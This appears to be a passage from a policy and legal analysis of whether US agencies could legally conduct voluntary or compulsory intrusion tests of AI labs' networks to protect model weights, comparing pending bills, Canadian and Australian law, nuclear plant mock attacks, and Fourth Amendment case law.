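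According to the Department of War, two senior officials must jointly recommend an exclusion under section 3252 on the basis of an intelligence assessment. The secretary, or one of a few other senior officials, must then find in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress.

Poor security might prove that a lab was a risk, because a foreign service could tamper with a badly protected model before the Pentagon received it. A refusal to be tested wouldn't prove this. The rule about less intrusive measures could lead to a test, because a lab facing exclusion could offer to let a government team examine its defences, and officials would then have to explain why that wasn't enough. The lab would be consenting under pressure, though it would stand to lose only part of its business.

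### Export controls and the June 2026 episode

Export controls can do a lab much more damage. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

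The episode shows how quickly the government can act against a lab without a new law. It is a weaker precedent for testing, because the government used its power to control the release of models, not to enter Anthropic's network. But a department that can keep a product off the market for nearly three weeks can demand substantial concessions before allowing it back.

The Commerce Department could try to make an intrusion test a condition of an export licence. The condition would at least be relevant, since export controls are partly meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and a test would show whether the lab could do that. The department has linked exports to security before. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have given some data-centre operators easier access to advanced AI chips if they met security standards, but in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind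 the rule.

A licence condition would bind the lab, but it wouldn't make testing part of the NSA's job. The Commerce Department could more safely require the lab to hire an approved commercial firm or to ask CISA for a test. The department could impose the condition only if the lab applied for a licence, and a lab that kept a model entirely inside the company, with no foreigners working on it, might not need one.

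Pressure of this kind could also invalidate the consent a test depends on. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), police told a woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't valid consent, because she had only submitted to a claim of lawful authority. If Commerce officials told a lab that its best model would stay off the market until NSA hackers had tested its network, the lab could later argue that it had no real choice either. A judge might have less sympathy for a large company with its own lawyers, especially if the officials had the power to withhold the licence anyway. The lab's consent would be more likely to hold up in court if the agency asked for it after the Commerce Department had decided on the licence.

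## What a new statute would have to say

Congress could specify in a short law who may test AI labs and on what terms. Canada and Australia already let their signals intelligence agencies work inside private companies' networks, and the United States has long staged mock attacks on its nuclear plants. The main American AI bills would mostly require testing models or reviewing paperwork, rather than trying to break into the companies.

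### The parts of a law

A law that covered the joint team's three-week test would need nine parts:

- An agency with the mission and the money. Neither section 394 of Title 10 nor section 6601 of the 2026 defence act clearly makes testing private companies part of an agency's job. The law should name one agency to run the tests, give it funds for them, and state whether the NSA and Cyber Command may lend it people.
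- A definition of the labs it covers. The critical infrastructure definition fits data centres better than stolen weights. The law should cover anyone who holds the weights of a sufficiently capable model, whether or not the company sells to the government.
- A choice between consent and compulsion. If tests are voluntary, the law should require a signed request. If they are compulsory and soldiers take part, it should expressly permit that, because of the Posse Comitatus Act.
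- Protection for the testers. The CFAA's exemption may not cover Cyber Command, and it doesn't affect the wiretap laws or California's rule on recorded calls. The law should protect testers who stay within a signed test agreement, under state as well as federal law.
- The cloud company's cooperation. A lab can't consent for its host. The law could require hosts to allow tests of the part a lab rents, with advance notice and a right to exclude equipment that other customers share.
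- Limits on what the agencies do with what they see. The law should make the privacy terms of a careful test agreement, such as quick deletion and a ban on intelligence use, binding in every test.
- Payment for damage. Congress could create a fund to pay a limited indemnity for each test, which agencies have little power to promise now.
- Reports to Congress. The existing notice rules are a poor fit for domestic tests. A yearly report could give the number of tests, how many teams reached the weights and how many flaws the labs fixed, with names in a classified annex.
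- An end date. Nobody has public evidence that government hackers find more at AI labs than commercial testers do, so Congress should have to look at the results before renewing the law.

A covered lab is hard to define, and two of the pending bills take opposite approaches. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, defines one first by the computation used to train a model, with a threshold of about 10^26 operations, and then by the developer's revenue and spending. Labs can easily tell whether they are covered. But officials could only raise the thresholds, so they couldn't extend the law to a company that had built an equally dangerous model more cheaply.

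Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, instead covers models based on ability. It applies to those that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. This standard is closer to what a foreign spy would want to steal, but a lab might not know it was covered until a new board had worked out how to measure those abilities. A testing law could combine the two approaches by covering every lab above a computing threshold and letting the agency add others by written order, which the lab could challenge.

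### Canada's law on invited help

Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects government computers, much as the NSA does. Under the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019), it can also work on a private company's network, in five steps:

1. The defence minister designates the company's systems, or a whole class of systems, as important to the government.
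2. The owner or operator asks CSE in writing to do the work.
3. CSE's chief applies to the minister and attaches the request.
4. The minister signs an authorization after concluding that the work is reasonable and proportionate. The document lists the activities, the laws they would otherwise break and an expiry date no more than a year away.
5. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, reviews the minister's reasons. CSE can't start until the commissioner approves.

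People who follow the authorization are immune from civil and criminal liability for anything they reasonably do under it, and Canada's main wiretap provisions don't apply. CSE must report the results to the minister within 90 days after the authorization ends, and the commissioner and a separate review agency receive copies.

In an emergency, the minister can authorize up to five days' work without the commissioner's approval, though the owner must still request it in writing. The minister can also extend an ordinary authorization by up to a year without a new review. An American law could copy the emergency exception only for real attacks, since a planned test is never an emergency. It would not need the extension power.

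Canadian organisations have used the system more over time. The commissioner approved one authorization for non-federal systems in 2021, two each in 2022 and 2023, three in 2024 and five in 2025, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The outside review is cheap, since the office's budget for 2025–26 was about C$2.6 million and the commissioner works part-time. In 2025 he ruled on 14 authorizations of all kinds, approving 13 fully and one in part.

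The Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons* in one of the 2025 cases shows how the review works. Two organisations, unnamed in the public version, wanted CSE to continue protecting their networks. CSE could keep unassessed information for up to 12 months, and information it needed for cyber defence for as long as it remained useful. The commissioner approved the work but found that one organisation's letter of request was dated after the minister had signed. He also wanted the minister to know more about how CSE might share Canadians' information abroad. An American test would benefit from having an outsider read the file that closely before anyone enters the network.

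It is less clear whether the Canadian law would allow a full intrusion test. The act bars CSE from directing activities at Canadians but makes an exception for testing "products, software and systems" for vulnerabilities. A deceptive phone call to an engineer is aimed at a person, so the exception may not cover it. For foreign intelligence work, the act also lists installing, modifying and disrupting things and keeping the activity covert, but for work on a company's network it mentions only gaining access and acquiring information. The 2025 decision describes CSE monitoring the networks and dealing with threats, but not carrying out test break-ins. A US law based on Canada's would therefore need its own list of permitted methods, including deception and planted software.

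If the statute gives testers immunity from lawsuits over reasonable mistakes, a lab whose training run they ruin may have nobody to sue, so Congress should provide the damage fund in the same law.

### Australia's compulsory assessments

Australia's approach starts with compulsion. The government can declare an infrastructure asset a "system of national significance". It had declared more than 200 by the time CISC, the country's infrastructure security regulator, published its *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review 2025* (2025). The declarations are private, and the Department of Home Affairs doesn't publish the list.

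The April 2025 version of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) lets the head of that department order the company responsible for such a system to assess the system's vulnerability to cyberattacks. The official must first consult the company and consider the cost and whether the order is proportionate. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone, and must deliver a report within 30 days of finishing.

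If the company doesn't or can't comply, the department can send its own staff or people from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's equivalent of the NSA. The company must then give them access to its premises and computers. Ignoring either order can bring a civil penalty of 200 penalty units, which was A$66,000 at the 2025 rate, or up to five times that for a company, which is still a very small amount for a leading AI lab.

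The law also gives companies a reason to do their own assessments. The government generally can't use a company's own assessment report against it in civil penalty proceedings under the act, but that protection doesn't cover a report by the government's assessors. An American law could offer the same incentive to ease labs' fear that a test would supply evidence to a regulator.

The Australian act defines a "vulnerability assessment" by its purpose, which is to test how vulnerable a system is, and leaves further requirements to rules. An assessment need not involve an intrusion. Officials who have been given access to a computer may simply inspect its settings. The ASD's clearest power to take over a company's computers is a separate one for emergencies. It applies when the company can't or won't deal with a serious cyberattack, needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister,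 and lasts up to 20 days at a time. The ASD may then change or delete data and programs, and its staff are immune from lawsuits and prosecution. The government must tell a parliamentary committee afterwards. The ASD couldn't use this power for a planned test, because such a test isn't a response to an attack.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US law already requires realistic simulated attacks on private companies' defences. Under 42 U.S.C. 2210d, which Congress passed in 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must evaluate security at least once every three years at the nuclear facilities it selects. The evaluations must include "force-on-force exercises", in which mock attackers try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides typically carry imitation guns that fire lasers.

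The statute has several of the parts an AI law would need. It names the agency responsible for the evaluations, sets how often they happen, and makes the NRC ensure that the plant corrects serious defects. It also requires a yearly report to Congress in classified and unclassified versions. The NRC may suspend an evaluation that would weaken security at a plant facing a heightened threat. An AI law should allow the same, because a test could make it harder for a lab to fight off real Chinese hackers.

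Plants know in advance when an exercise will happen, partly so that a separate shift of guards can protect the site during it. Advance notice makes the exercise safer but less surprising, and an AI lab would face a similar choice. A few people outside the security team could know about the test and check whether any suspicious activity came from someone other than the testers.

In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that supplied guards to nearly half the plants, to manage the mock attackers. Congress told the NRC to deal with such conflicts of interest. The same problem could arise if an AI lab's regular security supplier also ran its official intrusion test.

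The nuclear model is weaker on foreign governments, which are the main threat to AI labs. Plants must defend against a "design basis threat", a partly secret description of the attackers they should be able to defeat. But under a long-standing NRC rule, section 50.13 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reactor operators don't have to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the military's job. Copying this exclusion would defeat the purpose of an AI law. The law would need its own written description of the attacker, such as a state service with a stolen password, two unknown software flaws and six months to work. Without one, a lab couldn't know what it had to withstand, and different teams' test results would be hard to compare.

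### The bills before Congress

Warner's bill gives the NSA the largest role. A developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, and would then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which the largest labs could afford.

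The fine depends on how many days the model is on sale without the developer having obtained "voluntary security guidance" from the NSA, but the provisions on that guidance set no deadline for the agency to issue it. The bill also requires labs to give the NSA copies of the files that foreign spies want. A new board would recommend security measures for developers, including ways to assess the risk from their own staff, but neither the board nor the NSA would get the power to test a lab's network. The research test-bed in S. 4615, the Senate intelligence bill, would not grant that power either.

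The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department run a testing programme for AI models. Developers of the models that require the most computation would have to join before release, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Red teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to get round a model's safeguards, but would not try to break into the company. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and an intrusion-testing law should have a similar end date.

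The FRONTIER Act comes closest to testing the company. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million would have to publish a safety framework covering how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. An outside auditor would check every year whether they followed it. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

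Those assessors would judge whether a developer's framework and precautions were good enough. The bill doesn't mention intrusion tests, but it lets the department set minimum requirements for assessments, which could plausibly include a break-in attempt by a private firm. An assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult for a testing firm that earns most of its money from labs. An independent assessor might still hire such a firm as a subcontractor.

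In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would make the Pentagon prepare strategies for protecting the weights of advanced AI systems from foreign states. The Pentagon would also have to identify gaps in its own legal authority to deal with crises involving advanced AI. Identifying those gaps could produce a useful official answer on testing, but the amendment wouldn't authorize a test. Another House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), is about identifying risks and improving coordination with industry, according to the House Science Committee's summary. The summary doesn't mention testing companies' networks.

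| Proposal | What is tested | By whom | Compulsory? | Penalty | Intrusion test of the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | The model | The NSA's AI Security Center | Yes | At least $100,000 a day | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The model | The Energy Department | Yes | At least $1 million a day | No |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer's safety framework and precautions, including security of weights | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Yes, for large developers | Assessors can lose their licences | Not expressly, but Commerce might require one |
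| Harrigan's amendment | Nothing; the Pentagon prepares strategies | Nobody | No | None | No |

None of these proposals would expressly authorize government hackers to break into a lab. A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act could make an intrusion test part of each assessment and let the assessor ask CISA for a team. Adding an intrusion test to Warner's bill would be easier to draft, since the bill already includes the NSA. But labs might fear that the agency would hold back its guidance on a new model until they agreed to a test.

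### Whether Congress could compel a test

A compulsory test is a government search, so a statute requiring one would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The easiest way to avoid needing a warrant would be to show that AI development is a "closely regulated" industry, whose owners can expect less privacy.

The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers searched Joseph Burger's Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that take cars apart, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by telling owners that regular inspections will happen and limiting the inspectors' discretion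 over time, place and scope.

An AI testing law could easily meet the first condition, because keeping powerful models from foreign spies is a substantial interest. The second is harder to meet, since an agency could usually get a warrant without ruining the test. The third, which requires limits on the search, is difficult to apply to hackers because they choose their route as they go. The inspectors in Burger could look at cars and records during business hours. A testing law would need comparable limits, such as one test every two years, a list of systems that may be tested and a ban on opening users' conversations.

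The government would also have to overcome *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the hotel records case. The Supreme Court said in *Patel* that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Hotels needed licences and had to follow many rules, but they didn't qualify, partly because running one posed no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

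A government lawyer could argue that AI labs pose such a risk, since a stolen model might help an enemy attack power grids. The best support would be *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld inspections of mines without warrants. The court said an industry could qualify without a long history of regulation, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. A lab would answer that nuclear plants need a federal licence for almost everything they do, whereas the June 2026 executive order expressly disclaimed a licensing requirement for AI. If Congress passed a testing law and little else, a court might conclude that the law allowed an intrusive search of an industry that was not closely regulated. The government's argument would be much stronger after labs had been regulated for several years under something like the FRONTIER Act.

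Congress could avoid that risk by providing for warrants. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Supreme Court said that safety inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they showed that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. An agency could draw lots to set the order for testing covered labs, then ask a judge for a warrant listing the systems, dates and methods. The judge could issue it without telling the lab's security staff, so the test would still surprise them. If the lab's chief executive and lawyers received a sealed copy a week before the test, they could object to anything dangerous.

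A warrant against the lab wouldn't settle its users' rights, so the privacy precautions for a voluntary test would matter even more in a compulsory one.

Labs might also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment for a forced entry. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. But it said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally don't count as takings, especially when they are a condition of a licence. A security test that stayed within the terms of a warrant looks more like an inspection than a union visit, though the comparison is weaker if the testers plant software on a company's machines.

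### The case for a voluntary law

A law that made testing voluntary would avoid nearly all of these constitutional arguments and would probably produce better tests. A lab that wants to learn from a test will show the testers which machines are fragile, make extra backups and let them return to check the repairs, while a lab that fought the test in court and lost may disclose as little as possible and argue over every address on the list.

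There may also be too few testers to make testing mandatory. If a thorough test takes eight months, as CISA's did at one civilian agency, testing six labs every year would occupy four teams full-time. The Coast Guard had that many teams for the country's entire maritime industry in 2024. A mandatory law could require tests that nobody was available to carry out, or lead to tests too short to resemble a state's attack.

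Canada's experience suggests that some organisations will ask a spy agency for help if the law gives them clear terms and an outside reviewer. It is also a reason for caution about what happens inside the network. The Communications Security Establishment recorded 186 compliance incidents involving information related to Canadians in 2025–26, across all its work. The figure doesn't show how serious they were, but even a closely overseen agency makes mistakes. A company that can withdraw its consent has some control over the consequences.

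### The case for a mandatory law

If testing is voluntary, a foreign spy can target a lab that didn't volunteer. Suppose five labs pay for excellent security and a sixth keeps an equally capable model on a poorly protected network. The spy can steal the sixth lab's weights, and the other five will have spent their money without keeping the technology out of foreign hands. The sixth lab may also gain customers, because it can put the money it saves on security into better products.

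Volunteers may also come forward too late. Both organisations in the Canadian decision had experienced actual or suspected compromises of their systems. Help after a break-in is valuable to a hospital network that needs to restore its service, but much less valuable to an AI lab, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights.

Compulsion has worked in the nuclear industry in the limited sense that every plant in the programme must undergo the NRC's exercises, whether or not its managers want them. But an AI lab, unlike a nuclear plant, could move some of its work abroad by training models there, where American testers would have no authority to test it. A mandatory law would need to cover the weights of American companies' models wherever they were kept, and tests on foreign soil would still depend on other governments' cooperation.

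The best argument for compulsion supports requiring a test, but not necessarily one by the NSA. Congress could require every covered lab to undergo an intrusion test and let the lab choose between an approved private firm and a government team. Australia similarly lets companies arrange their own assessments first. A government team could test a lab without its consent only if the lab refused both options or repeatedly failed to fix serious flaws, and the team would need a warrant. Most labs would probably choose a private firm, so the few expert government teams could concentrate on the labs that asked for them and on the worst cases.

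That law would cost more than one that made testing voluntary, and a regulator would have to approve the private firms. It would also give Congress test results to examine before the end date. If government teams kept reaching model weights that private teams had failed to reach, Congress could require a government test at the most important labs. If government teams found little new, Congress could let the part of the law covering the NSA and Cyber Command expire and keep the rest.
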